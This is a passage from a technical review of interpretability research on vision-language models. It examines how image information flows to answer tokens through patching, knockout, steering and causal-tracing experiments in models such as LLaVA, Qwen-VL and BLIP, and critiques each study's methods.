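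The contents of these regions can still correspond. Kachko and colleagues tried to match different forms of 1,000 object classes, such as a photograph and the class name as text. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. In several comparisons at the middle layers, matching with the raw vectors succeeded less than 1% of the time, while matching with coordinates based on the regions succeeded more than 27% of the time.

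To test whether the regions affect the output, they moved the vectors at image or text positions part of the way towards a region's centre and let the model write:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × centre

Another language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the region's concept and how fluent it was. For each region, Kachko and colleagues kept the best result from 15 values of α, so the scores show steering at its best. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving the image tokens towards a region made up mostly of images scored 1.31, while a standard alternative, adding a single direction computed from contrasting sentences, scored 0.09. Human raters also preferred the new method, giving it a median score of 1.64 over both models compared with 0.30 for the alternative, though they rated only 80 texts across all methods.

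Steering also worked across the two kinds of input. Moving LLaVA's image tokens at layer 8 towards a region made up mostly of text scored 1.24, almost as high as moving them towards image regions. LLaVA had no mixed regions at layer 8, and Kachko and colleagues steered only towards regions dominated by one kind of input, so the model can evidently use a text-like vector at an image position even where image and text vectors do not normally overlap. The experiment has the same weakness as noise patching, because the input was a plain grey image with no visual content that could interfere with the inserted concept.

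Steering became unreliable in the late layers, and changing only the image tokens there mostly failed in both models. Kachko and colleagues suspect that the text tokens already contain the visual information by then, as one would expect from the knockout studies of the LLaVA models.

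## Two routes from the image to the answer

Knockout experiments show roughly when a VLM's text tokens stop depending on the image, but their results differ on how the last token gets its information. Results from Neo and colleagues suggest that the information comes directly from the image tokens, while those from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it comes through the query tokens. Kaduri and colleagues saw signs of both routes in longer descriptions.

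Salazar and colleagues call these routes the direct and the text-mediated pathways. A model that loses one route may switch to the other, so they relied mainly on counterfactual patching to find the route it normally takes. They used knockouts to test what the model could do without each route.

### Patching one group of tokens at a time

They studied three tasks, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. The recognition question is "What is the shape of the object in the image?", the spatial relations question is about where one object is in relation to another, and the localisation question is "Where is the circle in the image?". Each question ends with a request for a one-word answer.

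For each task, the study used 400 drawn images of coloured shapes on a white background. One shape sits above, below, left or right of the centre, and the relations task adds a second shape in the middle. The study also used photographs, with 146 recognition questions (mostly "What is the person holding?") and over 5,000 questions about position.

In the main test, the researchers replaced the vectors of all query tokens, at every layer, with those from the counterfactual run. If the original image shows a circle and the counterfactual shows a square, the answer "square" follows the query tokens. The table gives the share of answers that followed the query tokens, with the number of pairs in brackets.

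| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% (200) | 3% (61) |
| Spatial relations | 98% (200) | 91% (959) |
| Localisation | 0% (200) | 90% (1,770) |

The model thus named objects from the image tokens and judged spatial relations from the query tokens. Patching one layer at a time showed the same division. In recognition, replacing the image tokens changed the answer until the later layers, where influence shifted to the last token. Replacing the query tokens had no effect at any layer. In spatial relations, influence shifted from the image tokens to the query tokens at intermediate layers, and later to the last token.

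The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL behaved the same way, although the 8-billion version followed the query tokens in only 80% of the relation questions about drawn shapes. InternVL3.5-4B also showed the pattern, with somewhat lower restoration scores.

### What changes the route

Localisation uses one route for drawn shapes and the other for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph often contains several objects, so the model has to find the right one before it can give its location. That would explain why localisation in photographs involves the object's name in the question.

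But the two sets of images differ in more than clutter. The photograph pairs involve only left and right, because the researchers made them by mirroring, while the drawn shapes can also be at the top or bottom. Qwen's first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 drawn-shape images, and its accuracy is 100% only when counting the highest-ranked of the four permitted words. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated route for the drawn shapes too, so clutter can't be the only cause. Adding a few extra shapes to the localisation images would test the clutter explanation more directly.

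The prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues ended the recognition question with "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", replacing the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. Without the list, the same replacement never changed the answer for drawn shapes. Accuracy was the same with both prompts. Rewording the question without adding options did not change the preferred route in any task.

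This effect explains part of the original disagreement. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used list the possible answers, while Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects, the kind that Qwen answers by the direct route.

### How a model answers when one route is closed

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the unused route could still work. They applied noise patching to Qwen3-VL-4B, restoring the query tokens' vectors at every layer. In a separate experiment with normal images, they blocked one connection at a time, across all layers. The table shows accuracy in the noise test and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each connection was blocked.

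| Task and images | Correct with a noise image | Image to last token blocked | Image to query tokens blocked | Query tokens to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawn | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, drawn | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 82% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | 95% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
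| Localisation, photographs | 96% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The noise test shows that the query tokens contain the object's identity even in recognition, where they normally have almost no influence on the answer. Accuracy for recognition in photographs rose from 82% to 92% when a black or white image replaced the noise. When the last token can't attend to the image, the model can fall back on the identity stored in the query tokens, and accuracy barely changes.

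The model can also compensate when the query tokens can't attend to the image. In the patching test, 98% of its answers about relations between drawn shapes followed the query tokens. Yet with those tokens blocked from attending to the image, it still answered 89.5% of the questions correctly, against 25% with no image, so the information must have taken another path.

These results weaken the conclusions that earlier knockout studies drew from small losses of accuracy, but not those drawn from large ones. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy falls when the query tokens cannot attend to the image, which remains good evidence for the text-mediated route in their tasks. They also found that blocking the last token's attention to the image has little effect, but this is much weaker evidence against the direct route.

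LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this account less well. Patching gave the same overall pattern for recognition as in the newer models, with no sign of text mediation. But when Salazar and colleagues stopped the query tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the model scores with no image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

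They do not explain this result. LLaVA's query tokens may need information from the image that is the same for a circle and a square, perhaps just a sign that the picture contains a single shape. Counterfactual patching would miss it. The refusals that Kaduri and colleagues saw in InternVL2 under a similar knockout may have the same cause. If this explanation is right, the direct route in LLaVA works only when the query tokens have also had access to the image.

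The experiments' definitions of the two routes also leave some tokens out. The chat format places several formatting tokens between the question and the last token, and Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked them, so image information could pass through them to the last token. They mention this leak as a possible reason why blocking the query tokens from the last token does so little damage, even in spatial relations. The leak also matters for the direct route, because when an answer follows the image in the patching test, the image information may have come through a formatting token. "Direct" therefore means only that the information did not go through the words of the question.

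### Closing both routes, and longer answers

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested the formatting tokens separately. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count the objects of a given colour in a drawn scene and to reply with only the answer. Blocking the formatting tokens that open the reply from attending to the image caused no measurable loss, but blocking the question tokens did. The formatting tokens are therefore not essential for counting, although they could still be a backup.

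Another experiment blocked both routes at once, which is the proper way to test whether one serves as a fallback for the other. The questions identified an object in a photograph by its relation to another object and asked for its colour, and the model reasoned in words before answering. Preventing the reply tokens from attending to the image had little effect on accuracy as long as the question tokens could attend to it, but lowered accuracy when they could not. This pattern would be expected if the two routes can replace each other.

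Most of Salazar and colleagues' results concern a single answer word. As a check, they supplied the start of a sentence, such as "The circle is located at the", and found the same preferred routes for the next word. These tests don't cover answers in which the model has to work something out over many words, and the fallback is less reliable for those answers.

Osaka and colleagues compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning of up to 120 words. In both cases the question tokens had full access to the image. In two counting tasks, one with drawn scenes and one with photographs, blocking the reply tokens' access to the image lowered accuracy when the model reasoned first but did not harm immediate answers. The loss disappeared when the model received the same instruction to reason but had to answer at once, so the instruction alone was not enough to cause it.

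In the drawn scenes, starting the block after 32 generated tokens reduced the loss by about a third, and starting it after 64 left only a small loss. By 64 tokens, the model had often written down the colours it needed. Supplying a list of all the objects with their colours removed the loss, but the same list without the colours did not.

The query tokens therefore seem able to replace direct access to the image only for information they have already taken from it. Osaka and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says a yellow star is in the lower left of a picture and then has to count the green objects in that quarter. Its first answer does not contain the colours of the other objects there, so it may have to return to the image tokens.

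### Attention heads for naming and locating

The experiments so far treat whole groups of tokens as units. Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B for the individual attention heads that move information about an object. They compared two tasks. In classification, the model answers whether a named object is present. In localisation, it gives the coordinates of a box around the object, a much more exact task than Salazar and colleagues' one-word version.

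They took 50 photographs and a copy of each from which an inpainting model had removed the object. For each head, they saved its output at the prompt tokens while the VLM processed the intact photograph, and inserted it into the run on the altered copy. They then measured the perplexity of the correct answer, leaving out predictable characters such as the brackets around coordinates:

mediation fraction = (perplexity without object − perplexity after patching) / (perplexity without object − perplexity with object)

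For example, if the perplexity is 5 without the object and 2 with it, a head that lowers it from 5 to 4.4 has a mediation fraction of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. A negative value means the patch made the correct answer less likely.

Almost all heads scored close to zero. The few with large effects were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA's 32 layers (relative depths of about 0.34 to 0.50) and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL's 36 (about 0.44 to 0.61). Knockouts of four layers at a time pointed to similar regions. The LLaVA range also falls within the layers where most of the transfer from image to text occurred in earlier knockout experiments.

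Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that the two tasks depend on largely distinct heads. Of the ten strongest heads for each task, two were the same in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But among the top 50, the tasks shared between 15 and 20 heads, depending on the model. They shared 20 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, which has 1,024 heads, while two random sets of 50 would share only two or three. Some of the difference between the tasks may come from the form of the answer, since one ends in "yes" or "no" and the other in a series of numbers.

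They then switched off increasing numbers of the most important heads. Removing the classification heads made the model much less accurate at drawing boxes, while removing heads with mediation fractions near zero had little effect. They conclude that the model identifies the object first and then locates it.

The order is plausible, but the comparison is not very strict. Heads with little effect were mostly outside the important layers, so the experiment may partly show that any active head in those layers matters. A better control would remove heads that are in the same layers but have no role in classification.

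The experiment also can't show whether a head belongs to the direct or the text-mediated route, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched each head at all the prompt tokens together. A strong head might have been writing into the object's name or into the tokens just before the answer. Salazar and colleagues also leave identifying the heads that carry out each route to later work.

### Position stored on the words of the question

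Two studies from 2026 trace how VLMs handle left and right, and at first they seem to support opposite routes. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the model attaches an object's location to its name in the question. They asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about photographs and their mirror images, and swapped vectors between the two runs one layer at a time.

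Exchanging the image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect faded with depth. Exchanging all the text tokens had more effect in the later layers. Exchanging only the tokens for the object names changed the answer in a narrow band of intermediate layers, so at that depth the tokens for "dog" and "cat" must carry information about where the animals are.

Kang and colleagues then isolated this information. They placed 3D-rendered objects in the cells of a four-by-four grid over photographic backgrounds and recorded the vector of the object's name in the question. For each object, they subtracted the name's average vector over all positions, which removes what the word means and leaves what depends on the location. Averaging over objects gives what they call a spatial ID:

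spatial ID of a cell = average over objects of (name vector for that cell − name vector averaged over all cells)

The IDs formed an approximate grid of their own, with those for the left and right columns at opposite ends of one direction. To test whether the IDs affect answers, Kang and colleagues added the ID for one side to an object's name and subtracted the ID for the other. Across 11 models, this switched the more probable answer between "left" and "right" in a median of just under 65% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%.

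The IDs clearly have a greater effect than random disturbance, but the interventions were strong. The researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector and reported results for the three layers where steering worked best. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a location added to a word. The exchange between mirror images is better evidence that it normally does so, because the inserted vectors are ones the model produced for a real picture.

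Words other than the object's name also carry its location. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the IDs to the names reversed 72% of answers, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. In another test with 100 images, two objects stayed in place while their colours changed. Swapping the colour words in the question affected the answer in the intermediate layers far more than swapping other words.

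### Position stored across the image

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that most of the information about position comes from the vision encoder and remains in the image tokens until late in the language model. They drew three coloured squares in a row or column and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Their main results come from Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

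They began by patching the last token. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right and the question is which colour is to the left of green, so the answer is "red". The counterfactual image shows brown, gray and black squares and the question is which colour is to the right of gray, so the answer is "black". If the last token's vector from the second run contains only the position "rightmost", inserting it into the first run should produce "blue". If it contains the colour, the output should be "black".

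Patching in layers 0 to 19 left the model's answer, the equivalent of "red", unchanged. In layers 20 to 22 the model answered "blue", and from layer 23 it answered "black". The last token therefore first receives the position of the right square and then, a few layers later, its colour. All five models that Cui and colleagues tested went through the same three phases, and each switched answers in its late layers.

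The answer "blue" is good evidence that the model reads the colour directly. The inserted vector came from an image without a blue square, and the original question was about the red square. The model must have looked up "blue" after the patch, probably from the image tokens, since there was no reason for the query tokens to contain it. But Cui and colleagues did not patch the query tokens, so the position could have reached the last token through them.

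To find out where the position comes from, they replaced the vectors of the left square's image tokens with those of a square of the same colour from the right side of another image, and did the reverse for the right square. The colours stayed where they were, but the vectors now carried the opposite positions. Replacing only the vectors of the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but also replacing those of the background above and below each square reversed it. This worked when they replaced the vectors in the encoder's output, and at every layer of the language model up to about layer 24.

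The background tokens must therefore contain some information about position. The squares' own tokens also contain it, since a linear probe could decode the position from them almost perfectly. The patch may have failed because the old position, still present in the unchanged background, outweighed the new one.

The language model can also work out the order itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information by replacing each square's vectors with those of a square alone in the middle of an image, and the background's vectors with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Changing only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now reversed answers. The language model had apparently built its own record of the order on those tokens, and it can use this record when the encoder's is missing.

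This division varies between models. In Pixtral-12B, the encoder contributed little, and the language model seemed to construct the order itself in layers 8 to 17. Pixtral also scored only 55% on the squares task, where the other four models were almost always right.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached a different conclusion for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. They trained classifiers to predict each image token's row and column, and found that this information largely disappeared by the encoder's last layers. It then returned in the language model, peaking at layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. They infer that the language model rebuilds the layout from the order of the tokens. Their test is more demanding, since predicting an exact row and column requires much more detail than telling three positions apart. An encoder could keep enough information for "left" and "right" but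 too little for the edges of a box. The two teams also had no models in common.

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes on photographs by adding the probe's position directions to every image token. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. But for these figures, they chose how strongly to add the directions separately for each question, after seeing which strength worked. When they fixed the strength in advance and tested it on separate errors, the advantage over random directions was smaller but remained. The method corrected 33 of 114 errors across both models, and random directions corrected 16.

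### Whether the two spatial accounts conflict

Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference between these studies to the task. Kang and colleagues ask how two objects relate, and Qwen3-VL answers such questions through the query tokens. Cui and colleagues ask for the colour of a square, which is closer to recognition even though the model has to use a spatial relation to find the square. This would explain why image tokens lose their influence by the middle layers in one study and keep it until about layer 24 of 28 in the other.

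Cui and colleagues ask where information about position originates, while Kang and colleagues ask where the model puts it before answering. In a simplified derivation, Kang and colleagues show how attention could copy the positional part of an object's image token to the object's name, which would produce spatial IDs. This would require image tokens that already carry positions, as Cui and colleagues found in most of their models. The derivation also assumes that attention falls mainly on the object's own patch, but the strip experiment suggests that the surrounding background contributes too.

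A direct comparison would use the same pictures for both kinds of question. Researchers could show a model three coloured squares and ask whether the red square is to the left or right of the green one and, in a separate prompt, ask for the colour of the square on the left. Patching the query tokens in both cases would show whether changing only the question switches the model from one route to the other.

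## Causal effects found in the last layers, and what they show

In the LLaVA models, most of the image information needed for an answer has reached the text tokens by about halfway through the language model. The first causal tracing study of a VLM, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), instead found that restoring the model's vectors helped it answer almost only in the last layers. The study used BLIP, an older model that takes in images differently from LLaVA, and corrupted the images with noise. Both choices could have shifted the effect towards the last layers.

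### Tracing colour answers in BLIP

The model comes from *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). In its question-answering version, a vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors. A question encoder then processes the question while drawing on those vectors through cross-attention, and an answer decoder writes the answer from the question encoder's output. The question encoder and the decoder each have 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

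Palit and colleagues used COCO-QA, a dataset of questions about photographs, each with a one-word answer. They chose questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting. The counting score is low partly because BLIP writes digits where the dataset expects words.

The vision encoder produces 577 vectors per photograph, presumably one for each of 576 patches plus a summary of the whole image. Palit and colleagues multiplied them by random noise:

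corrupted vector = ε × clean vector, where ε has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5

They drew the noise once per photograph and applied it to every patch. A normal distribution with this mean and spread gives a negative ε about 42% of the time, and often gives a value several times larger than 1. The question encoder therefore received numbers with the wrong sign or far outside their usual range. Palit and colleagues had tried strengths from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, because weaker noise made restoration trivial and much stronger noise made it impossible.

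They then ran BLIP on the corrupted image and restored one vector at a time, each for one token at one layer. Their measure, Γ, is the restoration score applied to noise patching. On average over 200 questions, the only large effects in the question encoder came from layer 11, where they appeared at every token. In the answer decoder, the effects were concentrated in layers 9 to 11.

Palit and colleagues offered two explanations. The image may play no part in how BLIP processes the question until the final layer. Alternatively, the final layers may override the earlier ones, which could still have a weak influence on the answer.

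### How a restored vector can become corrupted again

BLIP's design suggests another explanation. According to Li, Li and colleagues, every block of the text encoder has a cross-attention layer between the self-attention and the MLP. The question tokens therefore take in information from the image 12 times, and in Palit and colleagues' corrupted run, that information came from the corrupted image every time.

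Restoring the vector for the word "color" after layer 4 makes it the same as if BLIP had been processing the clean photograph. But cross-attention in layer 5 and the six layers after it then adds information from the corrupted image, and self-attention brings in content from the other question tokens, which are still corrupted. A vector restored after layer 11 goes straight to the decoder, with no further exposure to corrupted information. The score would therefore favour the last layer even if BLIP used the image equally at every layer.

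This argument is inferred from the architecture and appears in neither paper. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. BLIP's text encoder follows BERT, a text model from 2018 that rescales each vector to a standard length after every addition. Suppose that at each layer the corrupted image adds a vector three times as long as the one it is added to, and at right angles to it. The restored content would then have 32% of its original length after one layer, 10% after two and 3% after three, so restoring a vector three layers before the end would do almost nothing.

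The decoder has the same weakness, because each of its layers uses the output of the question encoder, which is still corrupted. Part of the decoder's result also follows from how the score is defined. BLIP computes the answer from the decoder's final vector, so restoring that vector must give a Γ of 1 whatever the earlier layers do. A similar problem affects layer 11 of the question encoder, because the decoder receives information about the image only through that layer's output.

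The experiment therefore provides little evidence that BLIP processes image and question separately until the end. The idea that late layers override early ones is closer to what the experiment measured, but this may happen only because the late layers are reading a corrupted image. In a normal run, both early and late layers read the same image of a brown cow and would probably support the same answer. As future work, Palit and colleagues suggested restoring the clean image at several points, which would reduce this problem.

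### Early layers in LLaVA

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found the largest effects at the opposite end of the network. They asked LLaVA factual questions about photographs, such as "Which city is this building located in?" for a picture of the Space Needle. They first tried adding noise, but it had to cover 576 image tokens as well as the words "this building", and with so much noise, restoring vectors recovered little.

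They therefore left the image intact and replaced "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer depended on the image and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then copied the outputs of MLPs or attention layers from the original run into the new one, one token position at a time, and recorded how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

Their window size is the number of neighbouring layers they restored together. In LLaVA-7B, effects appeared with a window of one layer and became consistent across questions with a window of three. The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects, and early self-attention layers also mattered. For similar questions without images in Vicuna, the text model inside LLaVA, effects appeared in the MLPs in layers 4 to 7 and only with a window of at least five. Some questions combined a condition in the image with one in the text,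 such as which film by the pictured director won a particular award. For these, effects appeared in LLaVA only with a window of at least six, and middle layers mattered as well as early ones.

The experiment by Basu and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that LLaVA retrieves factual information from its early layers. Because both runs contained the same photograph, patching could only find components that process "this building" differently from "Taj Mahal". Restoring an early layer's output at those words restores the reference to the picture, and later layers can then get the building's identity from the image tokens, which are clean throughout.

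A vector restored at an early layer was exposed to a corrupted image in every later layer of BLIP, but to an intact image in LLaVA. This difference alone would shift the apparent causal effects towards the last layers in BLIP and towards the first layers in LLaVA, though no one has tested both kinds of corruption on both models.

Some of the early effect may also come from ordinary word processing. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda set aside large effects in the first three layers because the first MLP strongly influences the output whatever the task. The comparison with Vicuna partly addresses this concern, because Vicuna has the same architecture as LLaVA's language model but its peak came later. However, a landmark's name gives the model far more to look up than the phrase "this building" does. The window sizes also complicate the comparison, because Zhang and Nanda found that restoring neighbouring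 MLPs together produces a more pronounced peak than summing their separate effects.

Basu and colleagues also measured how much attention carries from one group of tokens to another. Most of what it carried from the image to the phrase "this building" came from the last 36 or so image tokens, in the first layer. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the picture, but Neo and colleagues' later knockout of the bottom row provided evidence against this. Attention carried the most from the phrase to the last token in layers 16 and 17, close to where knockouts had located this step in other LLaVA models.

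They also changed the weights of a single early MLP to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing an early MLP worked better than editing a middle or late one. This is good evidence that early layers are a convenient place to insert a fact, but weaker evidence that the model used those layers to retrieve it before the edit.

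### A second picture instead of noise

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman, Palit and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP again with a different kind of corruption. They used pairs of real photographs that differ mainly in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. The model had to choose between two words, one of them correct, and they restored the output of one component at a time at the token for the correct word.

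When they corrupted the image with noise, only the last MLP layers stood out for their causal effect, much as in Palit and colleagues' experiment, but when they used pairs of photographs, the middle layers stood out instead. They report the same contrast for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Because only the corruption changed between the two tests of each model, this is good evidence that noise caused at least part of the effect in the last layers.

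Their case that the middle-layer result is the correct one is less convincing. They argue that earlier studies also found middle layers important, but this assumes what the new experiment was supposed to test. They also cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can give "illusory" results, a claim Zhang and Nanda expressly avoided. A better argument is that pairs in which an image generator changed one part of a photograph gave a very similar pattern to pairs of real photographs.

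Re-exposure to the wrong image should affect this experiment too, since the goat image enters the question encoder again at every layer after the restored one. The effect is probably weaker than in Palit and colleagues' experiment. Their noise could make the vectors several times larger than normal, whereas the goat image produces vectors of normal size, which may leave enough of the restored content to influence the answer. If so, the method based on pairs also underestimates the effects of early layers, though by less.

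Golovanevsky and colleagues then restored single attention heads and looked for those with unusually large effects on all three of their datasets, which covered objects and actions, physical states, and facial expressions. They found three such heads in BLIP's cross-attention and classified them by the patches each one attended to.

| Head | Large effect when they changed | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
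| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text | Object detection: attends from a word to the patches that show the object |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Object suppression: attends away from those patches |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Outlier suppression: reduces attention to uninformative patches that usually receive most of it |

All three heads are in the first half of the question encoder. If BLIP processed the image and the question separately until layer 11, restoring a cross-attention head in layer 3 or layer 5 could not help it tell a puppy from a goat. This is the best evidence against Palit and colleagues' first explanation. The descriptions of what the heads do are less certain, because they are based mainly on attention maps.

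In LLaVA, seven heads between layers 16 and 31 had large effects for both images and text, and all seemed to suppress outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues infer that self-attention in LLaVA does not connect words with the objects in the picture. But they examined these heads at the formatting text "Assistant:", just before the answer, so they could easily have missed a head that carries image information to the words of the question.

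### Editing one part of the image

Two photographs of animals on grass also differ in their background and lighting. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) avoided this by editing only the relevant part of each image. For a question such as "Is the object red?", one tool outlined the object and another changed its colour. They checked the results by hand and discarded about 10%. Their 12,647 yes-or-no questions covered objects, attributes and relations, and they kept only cases in which the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

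In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, a successor of BLIP that passes image information to a full language model, restoring image tokens had the largest effect in layers 0 to 5, and restoring question tokens had the largest effect after layer 15. Both models seemed to combine image and question information in between, at about layers 5 to 10 for objects and 9 to 15 for attributes and relations.

At the last token, restoring attention had its greatest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP. Restoring the MLPs had its greatest effect later, at layers 18 and 23 respectively. Wang, Hu and Jiang also decoded these outputs with the logit lens. In LLaVA, the attention outputs gave words about the scene, such as "ski" and "woman", while the MLP outputs gave "yes" or "no". The late effect seems real here, but it has more to do with turning visual evidence into an answer than with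 obtaining that evidence.

They then disabled individual heads by replacing each one's output with the average of the others in its layer. In LLaVA, one head in each of the last three layers made correct answers less likely for all three kinds of question. Removing the ten most harmful heads for each kind raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%, while removing ten random heads gave 84.6%.

These harmful heads clearly show a causal effect in the last layers, but they may have little to do with vision. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so the heads could simply push the model towards one of the two words. A test on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, gives some support for this. Wang, Hu and Jiang used the heads they had found on the original questions, strengthening the helpful ones and weakening the harmful ones. On one version of POPE, the share of present objects that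 LLaVA recognised rose from 76.7% to 79.8%, but total accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.6%. Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", so the model must also have said "yes" more often about objects that were absent.

### Whole vectors and what each layer adds

A further tracing study shows why late effects are so common at the last token. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was present. It always was, so they measured the probability of "yes". They divided the tokens into seven groups:

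- image tokens before, on and after the object
- text tokens near the image, for the object's name and late in the question
- the last token

For each group and layer, they separately restored the attention output, the MLP output and the whole residual-stream vector. Restoring the whole vector at the last token had a strong effect in layers 18 to 31, late in both networks. Restoring the attention output there had its strongest effect in the middle layers. The attention weight on the object and its name rose sharply around layer 15.

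The difference arises because a whole vector includes everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, while an attention output contains only what one layer added. Palit and colleagues had restored whole vectors, which by itself biases the results toward late layers.

Li, Ye and colleagues also used noise, but found that middle layers play an important role. This may be because they added the noise to the pixels, so it passed through the vision encoder before reaching the language model. The resulting image tokens were probably closer to normal ones than Palit and colleagues' multiplied vectors. The test by Li, Ye and colleagues also has a weakness, because the correct answer was always "yes". A component that generally makes the model more likely to say "yes" would therefore appear to carry information about the object.

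They used the tracing results to reduce hallucination, in which a model mentions objects that are not in the picture. Their method takes the last token's attention outputs from the three layers with the highest restoration scores and adds them to later layers:

new output at layer l = output at layer l + λ × sum over chosen earlier layers k of (score at k × output at k)

The method does the same for the MLP outputs, then scales each result back to its original length. For LLaVA, λ is 0.26 for attention and 0.16 for the MLPs. The method needs no training and increases the time per token only from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds.

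On a version of POPE that asks about absent objects likely to appear in similar scenes, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. The best of four other methods reached 83.2%. On CHAIR, which tests written descriptions, the share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.6% in LLaVA, from 24.8% to 14.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.2% to 30.7% in InternVL2-8B. (The paper's formulas appear to swap CHAIR's two measures, but its values fit the usual definitions.) The two newer models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, gained only about half a point and one point on POPE.

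When Li, Ye and colleagues took outputs from the first ten layers and added them only within those layers, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE was 78.5%, slightly below the original. Restricting the method to the last ten layers gave 80.4%, so most of the benefit depended on the middle layers. The exact restoration scores mattered less than the choice of layers, since accuracy was still 84.4% without the weighting. The experiment shows where strengthening a signal helps the model. This gives some support to the tracing results, but it doesn't show where the model normally obtains its information.

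### Forming a decision and expressing it

After a model has classified a picture as showing an animal, it still has to produce the word "yes". Disrupting this last step changes the output even if the visual processing is finished. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) tried to separate the two steps in LLaVA-1.5-7B by varying the answer format.

They showed the model photographs of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the dog's breed from the last token's vector. They then changed the question and applied the same probes to new photographs. A probe stays accurate only if the vectors under the new question remain similar to those it was trained on, so a fall in accuracy at a layer indicates that changing the question altered the vectors there.

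Yu and Lee changed the prompt in three ways. Replacing a word such as "show" with "feature" kept the meaning the same. Replacing "animal" with "plane" reversed the answer. Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" changed only how the model had to express the answer. From the results, they divided LLaVA's layers into four stages.

| Layers | What happened to the probes | Proposed stage |
|---|---|---|
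| 1–4 | Changing the question made little difference | Taking in the image |
| 5–11 | Small changes in wording reduced accuracy | Combining the image with the wording |
| 12–15 | Accuracy rose again when the answer was "1" instead of "yes" | Forming the decision |
| 16 and above | Accuracy under the "1 or 0" instruction fell | Formatting the answer |

A newer LLaVA built on Llama 3 followed nearly the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy under the "1 or 0" instruction rose over a longer stretch, from layer 10 to layer 20, and formatting seemed to begin at layer 21. The stages in LLaVA-1.5 are consistent with the late MLP effects that Wang, Hu and Jiang found and with the late rise in the logit lens results in Palacios and colleagues' test.

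The evidence for a separate decision stage is indirect, because the probes identify the breed of dog, which the question does not ask about. The rise in accuracy in layers 12 to 15 means that the vectors under the two answer formats have become more alike. A shared decision could cause this, but so could other things. The correct answer was always positive under both formats, so the experiment never compared two different decisions expressed in the same way. Yu and Lee changed only the prompt and made no changes inside the network.

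Patching could directly test whether the model decides on an answer before it chooses the word for it. A researcher could take the last token's vector from a run in which the model sees a dog and must answer "yes or no", and insert it at the same layer into a run in which the model sees a plane and must answer "1 or 0". If layer 14 holds a decision that does not depend on the answer format, patching there should change the output from "0" to "1". If layer 25 already holds the word, patching there should make the output "yes". Cui and colleagues used the same logic to show that the last token receives a square's position before its colour.

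### Checks for a claim about late layers

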